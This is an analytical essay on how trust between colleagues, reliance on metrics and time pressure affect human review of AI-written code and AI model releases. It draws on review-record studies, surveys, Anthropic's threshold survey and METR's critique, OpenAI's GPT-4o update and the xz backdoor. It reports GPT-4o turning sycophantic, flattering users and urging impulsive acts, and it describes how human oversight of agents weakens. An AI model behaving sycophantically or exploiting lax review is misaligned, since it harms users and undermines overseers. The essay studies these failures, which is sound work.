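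Habituation is possible, but the code review records don't establish it. Approval rose over time, and people who reviewed several agents became more approving of most of them. The rise was 9.1 points for Copilot, the agent with the most data, and 3.8 points for Devin. Codex and Cursor showed no clear change, though few people had reviewed either one often. Reviewers may have stopped checking carefully, or they may have learned when careful checking is worthwhile. The remedies that Yu and colleagues propose, such as rotating reviewers, would help in the first case but would waste some of what reviewers had learned in the second.

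### Later findings

*Beyond Lexical Metrics*, by two of the same researchers, reanalyzed the data in Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026). It confirmed the rise in approvals, from 30.5% to 36.6% when each reviewer counts equally, but called it small. It also found that comments did not become shorter, vaguer or more repetitive, as they should have if reviewers were paying less attention. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and were about as likely to ask for something specific. Reviewers commented less often, but the quality of their comments held steady, which is more consistent with needing fewer rounds than with not paying attention.

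The follow-up did find that each reviewer's comments drifted away from their earlier ones, but in no common direction. Some drift is expected, because people work on different parts of a program over time. A classifier built on this drift could tell late comments from early ones only slightly better than a rule that called every comment late. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* also describes approval of human pull requests as showing no directional change, whereas the earlier paper described a decline. Both versions rule out reviewers becoming more lenient in general, but the contrast with AI pull requests is less dramatic in the follow-up.

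Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University dispute that oversight is weakening. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, they collected the pull requests of 2,860 GitHub projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, projects merged more than half of agents' pull requests with no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the share for people's pull requests. The median time to merge agents' pull requests also rose, from about 20 minutes to two or three hours.

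Agarwal and colleagues say that this runs opposite to the habituation result, but the two can both be true, because the first concerns how many changes get a reviewer and the second concerns how readily a reviewer approves. A project could start sending every agent change to a reviewer in the same month that the reviewer stops reading them. The two sets of records also overlap by only a few months. The Carnegie Mellon data are, however, evidence against the idea that people in general lost interest in checking agents as the novelty wore off.

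Their data are more worrying about who does the checking. The table gives the average share of a project's pull requests.

| Who examined the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only its author, or whoever invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

A colleague took part in about a quarter of the agents' pull requests and nearly half of the people's. The share with no human review is higher here than in the trend above because the table covers the whole period and gives small projects the same weight as large ones. Agarwal and colleagues note that the figures support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the person who invoked the agent counts as a second pair of eyes or as the author reviewing their own work. In the invented billing fix, that person is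 Marta. She can catch the agent's mistakes but not her own mistake about what the software should do. When she is the only reviewer, there is no social trust between reviewers to weaken the review.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report that 61% of agents' pull requests in the collection Yu and colleagues used had no recorded review. The figure was only 29% in projects that also supplied human pull requests for comparison, where 35% of the human ones had no review. In those projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of human ones, but their comments differed. About 26% of human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's work. Duma and colleagues counted nearly everything else as human review, including "thanks"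 and bare approvals, so their counts of human review overstate how much evaluation took place.

An instruction can result from careful reading, since a reviewer who spots a double charge may simply tell the agent to remove it. According to Rahman and colleagues, a study of 278,790 review conversations found that people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers approve agents' work with little scrutiny. The finding doesn't show whether the number of rounds fell as reviewers gained experience, and the extra rounds may just mean that the code needed more correcting.

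### A direct measure of missed dangers

None of these records includes a known fault, but a test by Anthropic did. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs commands, in an environment set up for the purpose. Partway through each session, Anthropic's research vendor replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 13.6% of testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

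This is the clearest sign of scrutiny falling with repetition, and it again concerns reliance on a machine. It covers one sitting, whereas Yu and colleagues covered months, so either tiredness or habituation could have caused the decline. Selection may also have contributed, because testers who clicked through requests quickly would reach their fiftieth sooner. Most of the failure was present from the start, as testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands before repetition had much chance to reduce their scrutiny. They were also working in a test environment, where they had no work of their own to lose.

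Anthropic published the results to argue for an automated check, which stopped 89% of the same commands, so it had reason to pick a comparison that made human approval look bad. Its usage figures suggest that people are more discriminating than they appeared in the experiment. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the agent's plans. They seem to save their attention for decisions that shape the work. A pull request is more like a plan than a permission request, so Ruth probably reviews more carefully than the testers did, though nobody has tested this by planting faults in pull requests on the same scale.

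Some users stop checking on purpose. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience. A team can see and discuss a decision to turn off approval requests. But if users approve requests without reading them, the log still records human approvals, and the team can detect the problem only by planting a fault.

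### What leaves no record

Later bugs are the best substitute for planted faults, but a bug enters the records only after somebody has found it. Bavota and Russo counted bugs that people had reported and developers had fixed. If the agent's change charges a few customers twice and none of them complains, both the change and the review that let it through are recorded as clean. Comparing two periods is harder still, because people have had less time to find faults in the more recent code.

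Good reviews can also go unrecorded. A reviewer may run the code, test unusual cases, find nothing wrong and approve without commenting. Other reviewers check the code before the pull request exists. In one of the Apache pull requests that Sajadi and colleagues read, a newcomer had submitted a large change, and a project member asked a colleague what he thought of it. The colleague replied that the newcomer had joined his team and that "we already reviewed his work". If nobody had asked, the record would not have shown that review. The member who accepted this answer was relying on social trust, and the record doesn't show how careful the earlier review was.

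## What reviewers say in surveys and interviews

Surveys and interviews can supply the reasons that review records leave out, as far as reviewers know them and are willing to admit them.

### Relying on people they know

Many reviewers say they rely on who the author is when a person wrote the code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 77.9% said that the author's track record shapes their initial trust in such a pull request, and 52.6% said that one way they check difficult logic is to trust the author's reasoning. This social trust need not replace inspection altogether, since respondents chose about three methods of checking on average.

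The Rust survey in *Trusting code in the wild* tested whether developers place more trust in people with higher standing in the community. The researchers mapped 6,949 developers who had worked on 1,644 Rust packages, linking two people if one had reviewed the other's code or if both had edited the same file within 30 days. They then gave each developer a centrality rating between 0 and 1, which was higher for people with many links, especially to other well-connected people. Each of the 206 respondents saw ten names and said how carefully they would check each person's changes to an outside package they used. The options were to refuse the code, read every line, skim it or skip the review.

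Of the 196 people who rated all ten names, 118 gave the same answer for everyone. Among the 78 who made distinctions, developers with higher ratings faced less scrutiny. The effect looks small for most people. If the researchers used the rating on its original scale, a rating 0.1 higher would reduce scrutiny by only about a tenth of a step on the four-step scale. Ratings for 92% of developers fell between 0.1 and 0.2, so the rating mostly separates a few prominent people from everyone else.

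The results for personal acquaintance were less consistent. When asked in general, 43.9% of respondents said that past collaboration always or often affected how carefully they reviewed. But when they rated named people, scrutiny was not significantly linked to either knowing the person or having worked with them. Respondents may have been wrong about what influences them, but the analysis could also easily have missed a real effect, because they said they had worked directly with only about a tenth of the people listed.

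The question was also about outside packages, which developers often update without reading the changes. Thirty respondents seem to have misread it as about pull requests to their own projects, and said they would read every line. Reputation may matter less for pull requests to one's own project, or people may be less willing to admit to skimming them.

### Care, reputation and favours

For *Why Does Code Review Work for Open Source Software Communities?*, Alami, Cohn and Wasowski interviewed 21 contributors to four open-source communities, including the Linux kernel community. They also attended meetings of a robotics community that had abandoned code review for lack of resources and wanted to revive it. The study concerned relations between people.

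The contributors said they reviewed because they cared about the project, enjoyed the work, learned from it and gained a reputation. They also described a gift economy, in which people who have received help feel a loose obligation to give some back. In these accounts, reviewers repay the community by reviewing and don't owe anyone an easy approval in return for a favour. They also treated rejection as normal. One Linux developer spoke of "rejection by default", and another said a patch could go through 20 rounds of review. Reciprocity can therefore support strict review, at least where everyone expects reviews to be strict.

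Some senior contributors admitted that reviewers treated their code more gently because of their standing, or that they could add code without any review. These admissions are somewhat credible because the contributors benefit from the practice.

The interviews are weaker evidence that strictness does no harm, because Alami and colleagues spoke to people who had stayed in communities where code review had lasted. They probably did not interview people who had left after a harsh rejection.

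AI changes how much effort authors appear to have put into their work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues report other answers from the same 239 practitioners, so their two papers count as one survey. Of the 128 people who gave usable answers about the effort behind a change, 57.0% said they put more into a review when they could see that the author had worked hard, and 45.3% said they switched to something like an audit when the author seemed to have done little more than write a prompt. One described such a change as "a document to audit rather than a collaboration to participate in".

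A review done as an audit may be stricter than one done as a favour to a hard-working colleague, but it may also teach the author less. The respondents mostly described differences in patience, feedback and mentoring, which need not affect whether a reviewer finds a fault. Effort was a more common reason for care than friendship. Of the 129 people who explained what made them feel obliged to treat an author carefully or fairly, 58.9% mentioned visible effort, newcomer status or a wish to learn, and 18.6% mentioned an existing relationship or service to the community.

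AI may also make it easier for reviewers to object. One of Rahman's respondents said that reviewing people's work takes empathy, whereas with AI-written code "I can be totally blunt". *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) found a modest sign of the same change at an unnamed large software company, where 31% of developers agreed that authors now took comments on their code less personally and 12% disagreed. Reviewers who use AI tools can also shift the blame for criticism to the tool. One imagined telling an author, "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me".

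### Stricter standards for AI-written code

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman and colleagues asked respondents the same questions about code written by people and code written mainly by AI. The table shows the percentage who chose each answer.

| Answer | Code by a person | Code by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the author's reasoning, or the AI's output if tests pass | 52.6% | 15.0% |
| Asks the author or prompter to clarify | 70.9% | 50.0% |
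| Runs or inspects tests | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrites some of the logic to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approves mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approves mainly after reasoning through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Blocks the change if something remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The first row compares social trust with trust in a machine, but the gap is only a rough measure because its two options differ in more than the author. The last three rows are more comparable. Respondents said they were more likely to run tests on AI-written code but less likely to accept passing tests as sufficient. Some explained that an AI's tests can be shallow or miss the risky behaviour.

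Reviewers said they relied less on the author and more on their own reasoning when checking AI-written code. If Marta can't explain the agent's billing fix, Ruth loses one of her usual ways of checking it. Reviewers reported using an average of 2.90 methods to check AI-written code and 3.03 for code written by a person. If they were unsure who was responsible for a change, 29.3% would stop reviewing AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for code written by a person.

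Rahman and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once the automated checks had passed. The answers depended on the type of change. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52.3% were likely to accept a person's version and 19.7% an AI's. For security-sensitive code, the gap was smaller because few were likely to accept either version (8.4% for a person's and 5.4% for an AI's). The question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation, so the researchers treat these gaps as upper limits on the effect of authorship.

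Respondents also described protecting their time by choosing which changes to review. About 78% said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common. Nearly two-thirds said a vague or generic description made them more likely to postpone or skip an AI-written change, and about half said the same of a very large change that nobody had split up. Only 8.4% said they tried to review everything fairly regardless of such problems. Reviewers who refuse to start a review pass the work of explaining and testing the change back to the person who submitted it.

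### Tired reviewers

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen for their heavy review loads. In July and August 2026, they surveyed 2,590 people from a random sample of those who had recently commented on code. Different respondents saw different questions, and 242 to 322 people answered each question below about what had changed since AI began helping to write code.

| Change since AI-assisted coding | Reported it | Disagreed or reported the opposite |
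|---|---|---|
| Code review is more mentally draining | 56% | 24% |
| Has less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |
| Review more often falls short of the thoroughness they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors are more often unable to explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| More often feels pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |

In the same survey, 35% said that at least half the time their reviews were less thorough than they wanted. The interviews suggest why. Developers said that changes had become larger and more numerous, and that managers counted how much code people produced but not the time they spent reviewing it. One said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Another said that lots of people rubber-stamped pull requests.

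One interviewee, a developer, linked this fatigue to social trust. Reviewers used to check code less rigorously if they knew the author usually wrote working code. Now, the developer said, every change needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". Part of the extra workload may therefore come from losing a shortcut that was often reasonable.

The interview and survey results differed on some points. Interviewees complained that authors increasingly ignored their comments and wasted their time, but more survey respondents said these problems had become rarer than said they had become more common. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads may see more careless work. Companies that listen mainly to their busiest reviewers could therefore overestimate how common these problems are, though those reviewers may also check much of the code.

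### What self-reports show about effort

Reviewers are the best source on whether they feel tired, rushed or reluctant to object. They can also explain decisions that leave no record, such as not opening a pull request because its description is vague. They are much less reliable on how carefully they read, and they can't report faults they didn't notice.

Claiming to run tests and reason through every critical case makes a reviewer look conscientious, so the 35% who said they often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted are more convincing than a similar share claiming to be thorough. Even so, an overworked developer may have a reason to stress the problem to an employer who could hire more reviewers. A reviewer who falls short of a high standard may also still find as many faults as a colleague who is content to skim.

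People may also misjudge how their tools affect their reviews. In another part of Newman's survey, 78% said that using AI had improved the quality of their reviews, while 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on it, which is a concern about automation bias. Both answers could be accurate if the AI finds faults that people would have missed but people read less themselves. Testing this would require counting the faults that reviewers catch with and without the tool.

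### A theory built from opinions

Agarwal and colleagues used a much larger body of opinion to work out how AI might affect code review. They collected 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads and selected 3,100 relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. Three AI coders labelled the claims in each document and supported each label with a quotation. One coder was neutral, one looked for ways AI weakened review, and one looked for ways AI strengthened it. The researchers then used the labels to build a causal theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

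In this theory, a heavy workload makes reviewers read less deeply, both directly and by reducing their motivation. Polished code also makes them less wary, because it looks like the work of a competent developer. Suspicion makes them read more closely. One person wrote of reading every line of AI-written code "like it's a puzzle", and the researchers expect such a reader to find more faults but take longer. The theory also includes a vicious circle in which people who skim learn less about the code and so become worse at reviewing it.

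Most of these relationships concern trust in AI or workload rather than trust between colleagues, and they are hypotheses for others to test. A thread can contain many people's opinions, and a blog article may come from a company that sells review tools or from an AI. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what people wrote about review, not verified practice. The theory is still useful because it separates influences that a survey might combine. Ruth can be tired, suspicious of the agent's code and impressed by its neat appearance at the same time, and whether she reads it carefully depends on which influence is strongest.

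### Suspicion and rising approval

Reviewers say they trust AI-written code less than code written by people, but in the review records discussed earlier, they approved more AI-written code as they gained experience. Several explanations fit both findings.

The simplest explanation is that suspicion starts high and then fades. A reviewer can approve more of an agent's changes than she did six months ago and still trust them less than a colleague's. Rahman's survey offers slight support, since the gap in initial trust was a little smaller among people who had reviewed more AI-written changes. But the correlation was weak (−0.13) and at the edge of statistical significance, and other tests of the same idea found no clear effect. The survey was also taken at one time, so it can't show whether anyone's suspicion faded.

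Alternatively, reviewers may still be suspicious but not have time to act on it. This would fit Newman's respondents, many of whom were falling short of their own standards more often. It would also fit an experiment that Rahman and colleagues cite, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labelling the revision as human-written or AI-written had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. People may say that authorship matters and then pay more attention to how the code looks or how hard it is to check. However, the developers judged single revisions, without the colleagues and responsibilities that come with a real pull request.

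Suspicious reviewers might also approve more because they choose more carefully what to review. Suppose an agent sends Ruth 100 changes, of which 40 are good, and she reviews them all and approves those 40. By the next 100, which also include 40 good ones, she has learned to recognise bad descriptions and leaves 30 of the poor changes unreviewed. She approves 40 of the 70 she reviews, so her approval rate rises from 40% to 57% without any fall in her standards. Many of Rahman's respondents described this kind of selection, though nobody has shown that it caused the rise in approval rates in the records.

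The agents or their users may also have improved. The two findings concern different people at different times. The records come from open-source projects in 2025, whereas Newman's respondents worked at one company in mid-2026 and Rahman's were a broader mix of practitioners. Some respondents may have become more suspicious after bad experiences with AI-written code.

Overloaded reviewers need fewer changes to review or more time, while selective reviewers may need neither. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask reviewers about their standards, track their decisions over several months and plant faults in some of the changes. If workload is overriding suspicion, even the most suspicious reviewers should miss more planted faults when they are busy. If reviewers are being selective, they should leave more poor changes unreviewed but find as many faults as before in those they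 read.

### The cost of confrontation

Some Linux contributors told Alami and colleagues that their community used harsh language deliberately, to limit the flood of contributions. Research at Google gives companies reasons not to encourage such harshness, even if their reviewers approve too readily, though the research concerns relations between people and predates today's coding agents.

Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues surveyed 1,317 developers about "pushback", their term for unpleasant encounters with colleagues during review (*Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, 2020). Pushback was relatively rare but harmful when it occurred, and the researchers warn that it can lead people to abandon projects. They also tried to predict it from review logs. Their measures caught most cases in which developers felt pushback but raised many false alarms, so a company could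 use them to prompt people to reconsider an exchange but not to decide who had behaved badly.

Murphy-Hill and Cheng (2022), in *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review*, also found that the amount of pushback authors received varied with all four characteristics. They estimated that this unequal pushback took up more than 1,000 extra engineer hours at Google every day, or about 4% of the time engineers spent responding to reviewers' comments. Engineers who were not white or not male spent those extra hours. A policy that rewarded confrontation would probably add to them, and nothing in this research suggests that harsher reviewers find more faults.

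Ruth can block the billing fix without being unpleasant to Marta. Alami and colleagues quote a critic of the Linux community who asked for communication that was "technically brutal but personally respectful". Harshness could even weaken review where authors choose their own reviewers, because Marta would have good reason to send her next change to somebody gentler.

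## Case reports from AI companies and open-source software

A case report can follow one decision from the first doubts to the consequences, which a survey or a table of approvals can't. Three of the cases below come from Anthropic and OpenAI and involve people judging AI models before release. The fourth comes from open-source software and involves no AI, but it shows most clearly how trust in a colleague can let problems through review.

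### Sixteen employees and a threshold

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. A model that can do this crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, specialist teams tested the model and reported their findings, a separate team criticised their report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

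Automated tests were no longer much help. Anthropic could have ruled the threshold out if Opus 4.6 had scored below 0.6 on a set of small research tasks, but it scored 0.612. In a test of speeding up code, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with experimental tools. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve even a 300-fold speedup.

The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. They were asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months' work on the software and tools around the model could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted these five directly. It reported that each of them had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection,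 and gave the result as 0 of 16.

The survey measured how much employees trusted the AI's abilities. Relations between colleagues became a factor in the follow-up, when someone at the company asked five people to explain an inconvenient answer.

Anthropic had a good reason to ask, since several of the five might have misunderstood the question. Their other answers were hard to reconcile with a yes. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, and others said it did very little for their own productivity.

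But asking only those five could lower the number of yes answers and never raise it, even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose four of the 16 really think the model has crossed the threshold, and everyone has a one in four chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, three of those four say yes, and so do three of the other twelve. Following up on the six yes answers removes the three mistaken ones, but nobody follows up with the person who said no by mistake, so the final count is three instead of four.

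The bias is smaller if everyone who misread the question thought it asked about something easier, because anyone who doubts that the model can do an easier job will also doubt that it can do a harder one. Some of the five may have misread it this way. This doesn't reduce the bias from those who changed their minds on reflection, because the eleven who had said no weren't similarly invited to reflect.

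### What the outside reviewers found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) repeated that none of the survey participants believed the model met the threshold. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later examined Anthropic's use of the survey for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, which showed that one of the five participants had never directly answered the question again. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

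| Answer | At first | In Anthropic's summary | In METR's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% likely | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

METR treated the miscount as a significant issue and the follow-up as a minor one. It noted that employees might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey, which is a form of objection cost. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it had seen only summaries. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more suspicious. He hadn't read the messages, but in *Claude Opus 4.6* he wondered whether they had in effect reminded the five how important it was not to say yes.

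METR was more worried about the survey's wording than about the follow-up. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would still have been 0 of 16 if all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%. Mowshowitz argues that even a 10% chance should count as reaching the threshold, because the company is supposed to rule that out. Employees also read in the survey that it was one of the main inputs to the decision, and the table with the key question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so they could tell which answer the company expected before answering.

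A yes would have had milder consequences than this suggests. Crossing the threshold required a level of security that Anthropic already had in place and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had decided to publish a report of that kind anyway. An employee who insisted on a yes would not have stopped the release, which makes it less likely that fear of doing so explains the change from five to none. (Some may have expected worse, since the survey's title referred to ASL-4, a stricter level of protection than the one Anthropic was using.)

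The review took place under deadline pressure. Anthropic's staff used Claude extensively to debug the software for testing Claude, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". The company warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This is a concern about automation bias, and Anthropic judged that it had not posed a significant risk for this model. Outside testers were also hurried. Mowshowitz notes that Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version for three working days, and that the evaluation company Apollo Research did not reach a formal assessment. This doesn't show that haste changed the survey result, because contacting five people takes more time than leaving their answers alone.

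A better explanation is that the company had run out of good measurements and relied too heavily on a poor one. Anthropic had not set a required number of yes answers in advance. It said only that it would expect a model over the threshold to get many, across most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 arguably falls short of that, so Anthropic could have published the five answers, explained its doubts about them and reached the same decision. Reporting zero instead made the evidence look much clearer than it was. The system card mentions that some respondents thought the model would already qualify with sufficiently powerful tools around it, which readers would not guess from "0 of 16".

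METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone (METR, 2026). Its own tests of the model persuaded it, as did the lack of public reports after the release that the model had automated any key field of research. The survey was a weak check, although its conclusion seems to be right.

Anthropic's right to veto publication also made the review less independent. Nothing Anthropic published suggests that it tried to soften the criticism, and METR reports no redactions. METR expected the company to correct its summary, and recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for people who put the chance below 1%. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the next such report, in August 2026. According to Mowshowitz's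 *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so.

### Testers who thought the model felt wrong

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model to ChatGPT users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

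OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released. Each new version went through automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what the company informally called a "vibe check". Employees had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test before release measured it.

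The automated tests of OpenAI's updated model looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in tone and style, but none named sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI launched the update despite these concerns because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" but did not say who had made it.

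In this case the reviewers had looked at the model and objected, though vaguely. The failure came afterwards, when the people who could stop the launch decided the objection wasn't strong enough. A tester who says that something feels off gives a decision-maker little to check.

The trial results that outweighed the testers' judgment were weaker evidence than they seemed. In training this version, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes may have helped make the model more agreeable. The trial before launch used the same kind of rating, along with users' preferences between answers and their patterns of use. A model that had learned to please people would do well in a trial that measured whether people were pleased. The trial could therefore miss the same problems as the training, just as Jonas and Ruth can miss the same errors when both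 start from Marta's explanation.

A hypothetical example shows how little such a trial can add. Suppose one update in twenty has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 24% chance of being faulty. If users like a flattering model as much as a sound one, a good trial result feels reassuring but leaves that chance at 24%.

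OpenAI's decision was less foolish than it now looks if testers often had misgivings about updates that turned out well. If they had felt uneasy about half of the sound updates, the chance of a fault in the same example would be only about 6%, barely above the starting figure. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raise concerns or how often they are right. A company that recorded both could judge how much weight to give a vague warning.

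*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, argues that OpenAI should at least have found out why the testers were uneasy before deciding to launch. That seems right, and it would have taken little time compared with withdrawing the model. The commentary also criticizes OpenAI for making no specific commitment to avoid repeating the mistake. This is too harsh, because OpenAI did commit to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when trials with users look good, although it didn't specify how strong those signals have to be.

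OpenAI also promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and tests for other misbehaviour had mainly been used to track progress. The company added tests for sycophancy, said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to run an earlier trial in some cases with users who volunteer to give feedback. These changes give the testers' objections more force, but we can't tell from OpenAI's account whether the changes worked.

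Reliance on metrics explains this case well. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline and gives no sign that anyone approved the update as a favour or kept quiet to avoid an argument. The decision-makers could have benefited from more social trust. They gave less weight to the judgement of experienced colleagues who had used the model than to the reactions of users who had no reason to look for faults.

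### A report writer leaves OpenAI

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and gave his reasons in an essay for *The Atlantic*. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he objected to the company's culture rather than to a missing rule. He thought sprinting from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

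Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. The GPT-4o update fits his description because OpenAI found the fault and repaired its process only after releasing the model to the public.

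Iterative deployment can also weaken checks before launch. In the earlier illustration, Ruth reads a change only if the chance that nobody else will catch a fault is above 57%. If she expects monitoring after release to catch half of all faults before they do much damage, reading is no longer worth her time. A whole team can reason this way without anyone being lazy or trusting a colleague too much. This reasoning fails when a fault does its damage before anyone can respond, which is the kind of failure Robinson fears. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to run more like nuclear plants.

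A Chinese retelling of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives a more concrete example. After an earlier incident had led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards, a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training but didn't stop the training. Somebody stopped it by hand two and a half hours later. Unlike an approval gate, this arrangement let the work continue until a person objected. The retelling doesn't explain the delay. Perhaps nobody saw the alarm, somebody saw it and assumed a colleague was dealing with it, or somebody hesitated to interrupt an expensive run. Each of these problems would call for a different remedy.

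According to the same retelling, Robinson had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. If so, people there may trust each other to build models well but have little basis for trusting each other's judgement about preventing disasters. Reviewers in that position could all work hard and still have the same gaps in their knowledge of safety.

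OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It also said it slows down when needed, according to "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). The News International mentions that OpenAI was pausing training at the time. Such a pause is some evidence that the company can slow down, but Robinson's complaint was about the routine pace between launches, and neither OpenAI nor Robinson has published how much time OpenAI's reviewers get.

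Robinson's account deserves some weight because he helped create the system he criticised, but it is one person's view in an essay written to persuade. His complaint is more plausible because Anthropic, a competitor with no stake in his argument, admitted that its staff tested Opus 4.6 under time pressure.

Deadline pressure is the best explanation of what he describes. His remarks about sprinting concern the time people have to check models, and in them he doesn't accuse colleagues of passing each other's work out of friendship. Objecting may also have become riskier around the time he left. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, with no reported connection to his resignation. Other employees could have taken the dismissals as a warning, whatever the reasons for them, but nobody has shown that they did.

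### Two years of helpful patches

The fourth case resulted mainly from trust between people. On March 29, 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, told a public mailing list for open-source security that somebody had hidden a backdoor in xz Utils, which many Linux systems use to compress files. On certain systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key take control through the program that handles remote logins. The two releases that contained it, published in February and March 2024, had reached test versions of Debian, Fedora and other Linux distributions but few systems in everyday use.

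The person responsible used the name Jia Tan and has never been identified. Jia Tan sent the project a small first patch in 2021 and went on to contribute useful work. Lasse Collin was then maintaining xz almost alone in his spare time. In 2022, people writing under other names complained on the project's mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to share control. Investigators suspect that these accounts belonged to the attacker. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that xz was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan could add code directly by the end of 2022 and was publishing the releases by the following spring.

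Collin had reason to trust Jia Tan, having seen more than a year of good work from him. In the earlier example, sixteen clean changes in a row were enough for Ruth to stop reading Marta's code. That calculation assumes that Marta's future faults will have the same causes as her past ones, such as haste or inexperience. An attacker seeking access will take care to submit good work until the attack, so reviewers can't tell an attacker from an honest contributor by a clean record, and the attacker may even seem more reliable.

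Trust in Jia Tan also made a warning sign easier to dismiss. The backdoor caused errors in a tool that checks how programs use memory. Richard Jones, a Fedora developer, later said that he had worked with Jia Tan to get rid of those errors before anyone knew their cause. To a colleague who believed Jia Tan was an honest maintainer, they looked like an ordinary fault that the two could fix together. Freund, an outsider, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and investigated until he found the cause.

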